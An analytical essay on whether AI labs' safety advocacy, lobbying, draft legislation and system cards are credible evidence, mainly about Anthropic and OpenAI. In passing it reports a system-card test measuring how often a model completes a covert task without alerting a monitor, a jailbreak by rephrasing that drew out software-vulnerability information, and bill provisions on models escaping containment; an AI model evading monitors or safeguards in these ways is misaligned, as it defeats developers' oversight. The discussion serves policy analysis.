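One of CSET's case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers valued it. But CSET concluded that the card had largely failed as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and seemed to push competitors into cutting corners. Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. CSET counted the delay as an installment cost and took it as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid that rush. The delay is a better signal than a donation, because a company that cared only about sales would have had little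 reason to wait. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a product was held back for safety or was not ready.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her about the paper and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as academic work, and senior people at the company discussed whether she should leave the board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not cite the paper as a reason. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. Criticizing OpenAI put her board seat at risk, which is good evidence that she meant the criticism but weaker evidence that her comparison was right.

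### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, describes how the company's advocacy could hurt its own business. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, reproduces the main passages. The company wrote that the measures it advocates "would apply to us" and could add to its compliance burdens, affect when it releases models and slow its growth. It wrote elsewhere that the approaches it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors". If that is right, the advocacy is a poor way to burden competitors.

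The wording is weaker evidence than it seems. A prospectus lists risks partly to protect the company from investor lawsuits (false statements in one carry legal liability). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them. Anthropic wrote only that its advocacy "could" slow growth and did not estimate by how much. Lansing infers that the company weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking, but an insincere company that expected to profit would have made the same decision.

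Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier model development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A rule that binds everyone puts a lab at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, because its competitors lose time too. Supporting such a rule is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity. But a sincere lab could refuse to slow down alone if it expected less careful companies to overtake it.

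### Which political costs come from the advocacy

Anthropic has also suffered politically, although such harm is evidence only about the conduct that provoked it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, clearly in response to its advocacy. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei replied by quoting Vice President JD Vance approvingly and pointing to the former Trump officials Anthropic had hired.

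Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, traces the company's dispute with the Pentagon to its refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation, whatever the courts decide, and lead customers to delay purchases.

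This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business to keep limits on how customers use its models, but only indirect evidence that it means what it says about regulation. The lost business may be more closely connected to what Anthropic says publicly. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, so the company's public statements may have been part of the reason for the designation. In September a divided appeals court ruled for the government and let the designation stand. Anthropic has since sought a rehearing by the full court.

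The causes of the June export-control order are harder to establish. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline until 1 July. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that the order began after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the White House that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question.

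Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) puts more weight on the fact that Anthropic then disputed how serious the flaw was. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) cites White House officials' remarks and blames a grudge Trump had held for six years. None of these explanations makes support for AI laws the main cause, so the order adds little evidence that Anthropic is sincere about regulation.

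Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. It still expects to keep supporting political groups. Relations are not entirely hostile, as Lansing notes that Amodei attended Trump's meeting of AI executives in September and dined privately with him beforehand.

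Harm that a company suffers for its advocacy is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it. Anthropic may not have foreseen Sacks's attack when it endorsed California's SB 53, so the attack shows little about why it endorsed the bill. But the company made its first donation to Public First Action four months after that attack and its second less than six weeks after the export-control order. By then it knew that the administration was willing to act against it. Continuing to donate is the best evidence that its advocacy is sincere, although a company that expected a friendlier government later might do the same.

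### Whether an insincere lab would pay the same

Suppose advocacy costs a lab c, including money and political trouble, and brings it commercial gains of R. A sincere lab also values the extra safety, by an amount S. Advocacy separates the sincere lab from the insincere one only if

R < c < R + S

If R is greater than c, both labs pay, and the payment reveals nothing about what either believes.

The money alone probably fails this test. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the $40 million it has donated equals a little over five hours of sales. At that rate of sales and the 11% adjusted operating margin he gives, the donations would pay for themselves if they raised revenue by about half a percent for one year.

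A reputation for safety could plausibly do that. Some customers want a supplier they can trust with sensitive work, and some researchers prefer an employer that takes the dangers seriously. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei presented caution and growth as compatible. He wrote that Anthropic would not take some risks "even if they would make money", but also that its revenue had grown sevenfold in nine months while it deployed AI responsibly. The prospectus also suggests that the reputation is valuable, since it warns that any safety controversy could significantly damage the business.

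Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic has used safety as marketing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety". The amended policy is a problem for the signalling argument even if she is wrong about the motive. A public commitment binds a company only if breaking or loosening it harms the company, and Anthropic's sales have kept growing.

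The political costs to Anthropic are larger than the donations but hard to measure. Its revenue still rose 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for the company. He mainly blames the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, and doesn't list politics among the causes.

The laws a lab chooses to support also affect c. Lansing contrasts Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047, at least as first drafted, with its endorsement of the far weaker SB 53. SB 53 required safety protocols that Anthropic already published, so supporting it cost the company little. Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have bound xAI, was arguably a stronger signal than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports complaints from safety advocates that Anthropic's draft federal bill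 would make a dangerous model harder to stop. If they are right, supporting that bill also costs Anthropic little. Peltzman's model implies that a rule can be profitable even for a sponsor it binds.

The condition is even harder to meet for those who fund opposition to rules. Investors who sincerely think AI laws are harmful gain when the laws fail, but so do investors who only want to avoid the cost of complying. Their donations to Leading the Future are therefore evidence of how much they want light regulation, but not of whether they believe AI is safe. OpenAI's support for mandatory independent audits of companies including itself deserves the same kind of credit as Anthropic's support for laws that bind Anthropic.

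### From sincerity about policy to the accuracy of a test

A lab that sincerely wants stricter rules is less likely to have invented a danger for profit, but it can still be wrong about the danger. In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The lab warns about 90% of dangerous models, and it also warns about 10% of safe models if it is sincere and 80% if it is not. A reader who thinks the lab is as likely to be sincere as not should raise the estimate of danger from 20% to about 33% after a warning. If the lab's paying for advocacy persuades the reader that it is 80% likely to be sincere, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 48%.

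But if the reader is certain that the lab is sincere and then learns that its test gives a false alarm 40% of the time, the reader's estimate should be only 36%. A poor test run by an honest lab is hardly stronger evidence than a good test run by a suspect one, and donations don't make the test more accurate.

Sincerity can even make a lab's words less informative. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the lab wanted a stronger response than the official did, though not out of greed, and a lab that cares intensely about AI risk may want a much stronger one. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, sees this difficulty in practice. He thinks suspicion of Anthropic's transparency has been somewhat exaggerated, because a company that believes AI is dangerous can expect honest information to help its cause. But he argues that a lab cannot easily be a neutral source of warnings while it pursues controversial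 policies, because people will discount what it says.

A lab's political sacrifices do least to make its claims of safety believable. When the government objected to Fable in June, Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Anthropic's support for AI laws did not remove its interest in getting the product back on sale. Its statement about competing models was more useful because other people could test it. Dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. They had some interest in the matter, since companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, but they did not rely on Anthropic's word.

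A lab's disclosure of bad news about its own models bears more directly on whether to believe a particular report than its spending on rules does. Anthropic told investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors. If so, admitting that a safeguard failed can bring the company more scrutiny, and a company that cared only about its image would prefer to leave the admission out. That makes the admission easier to believe, but not the reassuring conclusions in the same report.

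## The view that labs use safety talk to keep stronger rules away

Some critics suspect that the labs want weak rules, and that a lab supports voluntary commitments, a mild law or its own draft of a law so that legislators won't pass anything stricter. On this view, a system card is politically useful because it suggests that the company is already careful and needs little supervision. These critics therefore distrust reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones, unlike critics who accuse the labs of fear-mongering.

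### What a mild rule is worth to a lab

A lab can benefit from a law that binds it even if every competitor bears the same costs. Suppose it sees a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $1 billion, an expected cost of $400 million. A mild law would cost it $50 million and reduce the chance of the strict one to 10%, so its total expected cost would fall to $150 million. The mild law would therefore save the lab an expected $250 million. In the signalling argument, that saving is part of R, the commercial gain from advocacy, and a larger R makes the lab's support weaker evidence of sincerity.

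John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled a similar strategy by polluters in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens must spend money and effort to organise for a law, so companies can discourage them by cleaning up voluntarily. They also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, using membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. The public doesn't necessarily lose from this, since it gets some of the benefit without spending money and effort on a political campaign.

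In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Congress has still not required such testing. The promises may have reduced the pressure for a law, although Congress seldom passes major technology laws anyway.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. This could have happened because the labs steered legislators towards mild rules, or because the strict bills lacked votes.

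### How companies influence what regulators consider

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Besides weak or absent rules, the experts feared rules that were too focused on some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
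| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or industry influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Self-reported evaluations fit information management best, but they can also help set the agenda if legislators start to equate safety with what the labs' tests measure. The counts show how many experts thought of a channel, so one that few mentioned could still be the most effective. The interviews also took place before the labs and their investors spent heavily on elections.

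In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use some protective techniques to avoid existing law. For instance, a company might train a model on synthetic data and then argue that privacy rules don't apply. They also argue that companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

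Yew and Judge describe how companies can use safety work politically, but this does not prove that any particular lab did the work for that reason. A sound test for biological weapons knowledge can still help a lobbyist argue that outside tests are unnecessary. When a lobbyist uses a test this way, that is a reason to check whether it supports the conclusion, because a good test of one danger does not make outside tests for other dangers unnecessary.

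Companies also use danger claims to argue against rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how companies and governments present safety rules as a handicap in a race with China. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". So a lab that opposes rules may do better if people think the greatest danger of AI is another country getting it first than if they think AI is harmless.

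### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The best-known evidence that a lab asked for regulation in public and resisted it in private comes from Billy Perrigo's report for Time, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Perrigo used documents that Time obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that the draft AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, while accepting that people could put it to high-risk uses.

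The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave developers of the underlying models fewer duties. OpenAI said European policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed such systems safely. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Time that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but objected when anyone proposed to make that work the legal minimum.

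The private paper came eight months before Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, so it does not show OpenAI telling two governments opposite things at the same time. The two positions are also compatible, because Altman wanted licences only for models above a capability threshold, and GPT-3 was probably below any threshold he had in mind. About a week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which is harder to reconcile with his testimony. He withdrew the threat within days. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for products it was already selling, but weaker evidence that its own lobbying secured them, since larger companies were lobbying for similar changes.

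OpenAI has since proposed federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then preempt the states. The plan would extend those protections to the whole country, but states, which had treated them as a first step, could not require anything stronger until Congress acted again.

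### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for federal action on AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. But when Politico published the company's draft bill on 16 October, the loudest complaints were that it was too weak.

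Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only in narrow circumstances. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Requiring the risk to be imminent may exclude many serious dangers, such as a model that gradually makes biological attacks easier over several years.

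A federal judge would decide whether to block a model, and the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and argue its own case, separately from anything an independent evaluator had found. As Hashim explains, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because a dangerous model would be so hard to block.

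The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to write standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The FRONTIER Act does set requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits. The lack of rulemaking power could matter even more over time, because if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, a fixed standard may soon be out of date, and only Congress could replace it.

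The two bills are more alike on preemption. Both would displace state laws on frontier AI and leave child safety laws in place. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

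The FRONTIER Act is open to criticism as a standard of comparison. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the discussion draft it grew out of the best federal framework so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. Hashim found some parts of Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its security requirements for AI companies and its treatment of models that escape containment and of AI that automates AI research. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to include these provisions.

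### Anthropic's defence of the draft

Anthropic first stood by the text. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had advocated since June and described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Days later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026), the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". He promised to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

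Cimino said that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he defended the court's role by comparing it to how the government handles urgent risks from chemicals or in workplaces. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar should not be so high that officials could never use it when needed.

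Anthropic has unusually good reason to fear that a president could use safety powers against critics, after its dispute with the Pentagon and the June export-control order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the order came without any public explanation. People who don't care about Anthropic's profits might also want a judge to check how a president uses those powers.

The fear of abuse is a better argument for involving the courts than for the particular standard in the draft. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and have a court review it quickly afterwards. He notes that the workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order from a judge without notifying the company first. Either arrangement would give a company some protection from an unjustified order without leaving a dangerous model available while lawyers argued.

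It is also unclear how much the draft would protect developers. Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it might not have prevented the June order. The Next Web reports that the text bars any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. If that bar covers national security powers, the draft would protect developers from more kinds of abuse but also remove more ways to stop a dangerous model.

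Anthropic wanted limits on government enforcement before its disputes with the Trump administration began. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, it asked California's legislators to drop the bill's proposed regulator. It also asked that, where no harm had yet occurred, enforcement be limited mostly to cases of missing or misleading safety plans or imminent catastrophic risk. Recent abuse therefore cannot fully explain similar limits in the 2026 draft. The company may have believed all along that regulators would make poor technical decisions, or it may have wanted to keep control of its own releases.

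No revised draft appears to have become public by early December. On 7 December, Amodei gave a different account of the first draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that he had not read it, that his staff had gone beyond their task by producing a complete document, and that its preemption language was too broad. Careless drafting could explain the preemption clause, but it does not explain the court standard well, because Cimino had defended that standard after several days of criticism.

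In the same post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei named measures that Anthropic would support, including mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow down AI that improves AI, and limits on releases for safety reasons. He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. These measures are much stronger than those in the leaked draft, but so far Anthropic has only promised to support them.

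### Evidence that would separate the two charges

Critics accuse Anthropic both of seeking rules that are too strong and of seeking rules that are too weak. EconoTimes notes that in December some social media users asked whether the company's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors, less than two months after safety advocates had attacked its bill as too weak. Amodei has pointed out that both camps criticise the company. But this doesn't show that its position is reasonable, because a company that wanted only profit could also be criticised from both sides.

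Both charges could be true of the same rule. A law that required long reports but gave no one the power to act on them might be expensive for a small developer and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In most cases, though, a lab trying to burden its competitors would behave differently from one trying to avoid regulation.

A lab trying to burden competitors needs enforced duties that are hard for others to meet. It would resist exemptions for smaller companies and might welcome licences. If it were trying to keep stricter rules away, it would instead ask for light duties and limits on what governments can do later. Most of the disputed provisions in Anthropic's draft fit this second aim. Evaluators without licences would be cheap for rivals as well as for Anthropic, and a high bar for blocking models would protect every developer.

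Competitors' reactions are also evidence, since companies usually oppose rules that hurt them more than their rivals. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act as signed and wants Congress to copy it, and even Leading the Future backed the final version. This suggests that they expected the law to burden them little, or preferred it to the likely alternative. Their support counts against the idea that Anthropic backed the RAISE Act mainly to hurt OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out harm to smaller developers.

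The technology industry's history gives some reason to take the charge of avoiding regulation more seriously. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the industry has rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors, and that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. This record is only modest evidence, because frontier labs may differ from older technology companies and Altman did ask for licences.

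The timing of a lab's support for regulation could also help show its motive. A lab that backs mild rules to keep out stricter ones should lose interest once the threat of stricter rules has passed, while a lab that wants to burden competitors should keep pushing. Hashim thinks stronger state laws were imminent when Anthropic circulated its draft, which fits an attempt to forestall them. But Congress was also paying more attention to AI by then, so a sincere advocate would have chosen the same moment. Anthropic's behaviour when no stricter law seemed likely would be better evidence of its motive.

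The clearest evidence would come from how a lab responds when legislators strengthen a bill it already supports. Suppose an amendment let an agency raise safety standards over time, allowed states to set stricter rules, and placed the same burden on every large developer. A lab that mainly wanted to burden its large competitors would gain little from the amendment, and a lab trying to avoid regulation would be worse off. If Anthropic supported the amendment in private negotiations as well as in public, both motives would become less plausible. If it asked for weaker standards or broader preemption in return for its support, that would be strong evidence that it was using a mild law to keep a stricter one away.

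## The view that only checkable evidence should count

The disputes over Anthropic's draft bill, its donations and its quarrels with the government are all about what the company wants. But if other people can repeat a test and get the same score, that score is equally good evidence whether or not the company that published it funds a super PAC. On this view, a developer's politics should affect readers' trust only in the parts of a safety report that they can't check, and those parts deserve little weight anyway.

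*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) comes close to this position in its study of the fact sheets that vendors fill in when they sell AI to public agencies. It recommends that the GovAI Coalition, a group of such agencies, not certify products on vendors' answers alone, and that agencies have the means to run their own tests. Legal risk and competition make vendors cautious about what they disclose, and they often know little about the models they build on, so even a vendor with no political interests could produce an unreliable fact sheet.

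### Argument and testimony

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of what the person said. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap calls it a fallacy when the attack is irrelevant, which leaves open that some are relevant. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton considered such an argument valid when the facts about the person bear on the conclusion.

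Others can check each step of a proof, so the mathematician's bias doesn't matter. With testimony, the listener's main reason to believe a statement is that the speaker seems honest and competent, so the speaker's bias is relevant. This is why a lawyer may ask who is paying an expert witness.

Safety reports mix test results with the developer's judgments about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test in which the model tries to complete a covert task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it answered without reasoning first and in 13.9% when it reasoned. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% with or without reasoning, against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining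 oversight.

Readers have to trust Anthropic for the percentages, but they can judge for themselves the conclusion it draws from them. Someone who considers a rise from 15% to 22% significant can say so without mentioning Anthropic's donations, and someone who agrees with Anthropic can cite the 13.9% figure.

### What a system card asks readers to take on trust

Anthropic published this card on 1 September 2026 and ran most of the tests itself. The table sorts some of the card's contents by how much an outsider could check.

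| Kind of evidence | Example | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public test of a model on general sale | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | Most of it, by repeating the test |
| Public test of a restricted model | ExploitBench: working attacks in 222 of 410 runs | The method, but the score only with special access |
| In-house test | OSS-Fuzz: full control of the program in 17 cases | The method as Anthropic describes it |
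| Expert ratings | Biologists' median score of 2 out of 4 for help with weapons | The scoring rules and the spread of ratings |
| Test on private data | CoBench, which uses Anthropic's own code, logs and messages | Whether the conclusion follows from the score |
| Withheld measurements and staff impressions | Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Almost nothing |

The public can't always check a score from a public test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it checks automatically whether each attack worked. But Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. A customer who ran it on Fable 5.1 would mostly be testing Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, because Fable sends it the requests that its filters flag.

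Expert ratings can be informative even though nobody can repeat them exactly. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the disagreement, which let readers see uncertainty in the ratings that an average would have hidden.

The least checkable evidence supports one of the card's most important conclusions. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers and had not dramatically accelerated their work. The most significant factor, it wrote, was its staff's daily experience with the model. It described the model's weaknesses in general terms without quoting examples, and it withheld many of its measures of acceleration because it considered them sensitive. Anthropic used to rely on automated tests as well, but recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it did not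 run them for Mythos 5.1.

As the models improved, staff judgement replaced test scores, and readers had more reason to ask what Anthropic stood to gain. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the card for the next version, discusses the same subject under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### When silence counts as bad news

A developer could publish only reproducible results and still mislead people by leaving out the bad ones. In 1981 two economists described conditions under which such omissions would not mislead people.

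In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even without competitors.

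In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold but not misreport them. He thought the model could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator.

SB 53 partly meets the first condition because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But Milgrom pointed out that his buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card usually can't verify this because they don't know which tests the developer ran.

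This uncertainty lets a developer hide bad results. Suppose a test gives a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and readers think there is an even chance that the developer ran it. A developer with a score below about 41 does best to stay silent. Silence could mean that there was no test, in which case the expected score is 50, or that the score was below 41, in which case it averages about 21. Given both possibilities, readers should treat silence as a score of about 41, which greatly helps a developer that scored 5. If readers were 90% sure that the developer had run the test, they should treat silence as a score of only about 24.

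The inference works better for tests that readers already know about. CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, appeared in earlier Anthropic cards, so its absence from the September card might have looked suspicious. Anthropic explained that it had retired the test because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Nobody outside the company could have asked for such an explanation about a test they had never heard of.

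Long reports also allow selective reporting, because readers can absorb only a few of the results. Milgrom found that a salesman facing a buyer with this limit would report the most favourable data. If a developer runs 50 tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, its five best will average about 94. A reader who knows there were 50 tests can allow for this, but one who thinks there were only five will take 94 as the overall average, when it is actually about 50.

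*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. It also suggests publishing a hash of a confidential test plan before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a document. A reviewer could use it later to confirm that the developer had not changed the plan.

Labs choose which results to publish, which also weakens the claim that their politics matter only for testimony. To interpret a missing score, readers need to know which result the developer would want to hide. Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer to think better of the product, but a lab that supports regulation might leave out a low score on a dangerous skill, while one that opposes it would be more likely to leave out a high score.

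### Whether rival labs check one another

Competing informants might reveal what a single developer leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that a decision-maker who knows what information exists and what the informant wants may not need competition. Without that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can help a great deal when the informants' interests are strongly opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a condition under which everything is disclosed: whatever the truth is, at least one informant must want it known.

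Rival labs sometimes meet this condition. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also trains its own models, and its researchers reportedly raised the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic defended itself with a claim about an OpenAI model that others could test.

Rivals are less useful for checking private evidence. They can buy access to a competitor's commercially available models, but they cannot inspect its internal models or unpublished tests. They also don't always check what they can. In the September card, Anthropic ran some tests of other developers' models itself, but it generally took their scores from the developers' own publications or from public leaderboards. A table comparing several labs' models may therefore contain unchecked claims from several companies.

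Some bad news would also suit none of the labs. If a lab discovered that every company's safeguards, including its own, shared the same weakness, publishing this could alarm its customers and strengthen the case for rules that bind it. A lab that wanted regulation might publish anyway, but one that opposed it would have two reasons to keep quiet. Academics and independent evaluators are more likely to report such a problem, if they have enough access to find it.

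### How much news of lobbying should change an estimate

A numerical example helps to compare the importance of political motive with that of outside checks. All the inputs are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model poses a high risk. If the risk is low, any developer reports "low risk" 95% of the time. If the risk is high, a candid developer still reports "low risk" 20% of the time, perhaps because its tests missed something. A developer that shades its reports, by choosing favourable tests or wording, does so 70% of the time. If h is the chance of a "low risk" report when the risk is high, the reader's estimate of high risk after such a report should be

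0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8 × 0.95)

This gives 5% for a candid developer and 15.6% for one that shades the truth. For a reader who thinks the two are equally likely, h is 45%, which gives 10.6%.

The reader then learns that the developer has been lobbying and raises the chance of shading from 50% to 60%. The estimate of high risk rises only to 11.6%. A reader who instead takes the lobbying as a sign of sincerity, and lowers the chance of shading to 40%, should arrive at 9.5%. On these assumptions, the two interpretations of the lobbying lead to estimates about two percentage points apart.

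An independent check changes the estimate much more. Suppose an outside evaluator says "low" in 90% of low-risk cases and 10% of high-risk cases. Once the reader has learned of the lobbying, the estimate is 11.6%. It falls to about 1.4% if the evaluator says "low" and rises to about 54% if the evaluator says "high".

These figures hold only if the evaluator's errors are independent of the developer's. If the evaluator used the developer's data and therefore missed half of the high risks that the developer had missed or hidden, a "low" verdict would reduce the estimate only to about 6.8%. This is a realistic concern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release mainly from benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic provided, along with background information about earlier models. It ran only a few tests of its own.

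Lobbying would matter more under different assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Estimate before news of lobbying | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| The chance of high risk starts at 50% | 32.1% | 34.5% |
| In high-risk cases, a candid developer reports "low" 5% of the time and a shading one 95% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| The news raises the chance of shading from 10% to 90% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
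| All three changes together | 12.8% | 47.5% |

The last row shows that news about motive can be important, but only if it is very revealing. To move a reader from 10% to 90%, lobbying would have to be 81 times as common among developers that shade as among candid ones. A leaked instruction to change a test result might be that revealing, but a donation to a political group is not, since sincere companies make donations too. The original move from 50% to 60% requires lobbying to be only 1.5 times as common. Even a change that small could matter to an official already close to blocking a release.

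### Evidence that developers cannot publish

One difficulty with this view is that some of the most important evidence is dangerous to publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, warns that publishing the exact prompts could help people misuse models. Publishing them could also spoil the test, because developers might train their models on the prompts. The paper proposes publishing overall results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

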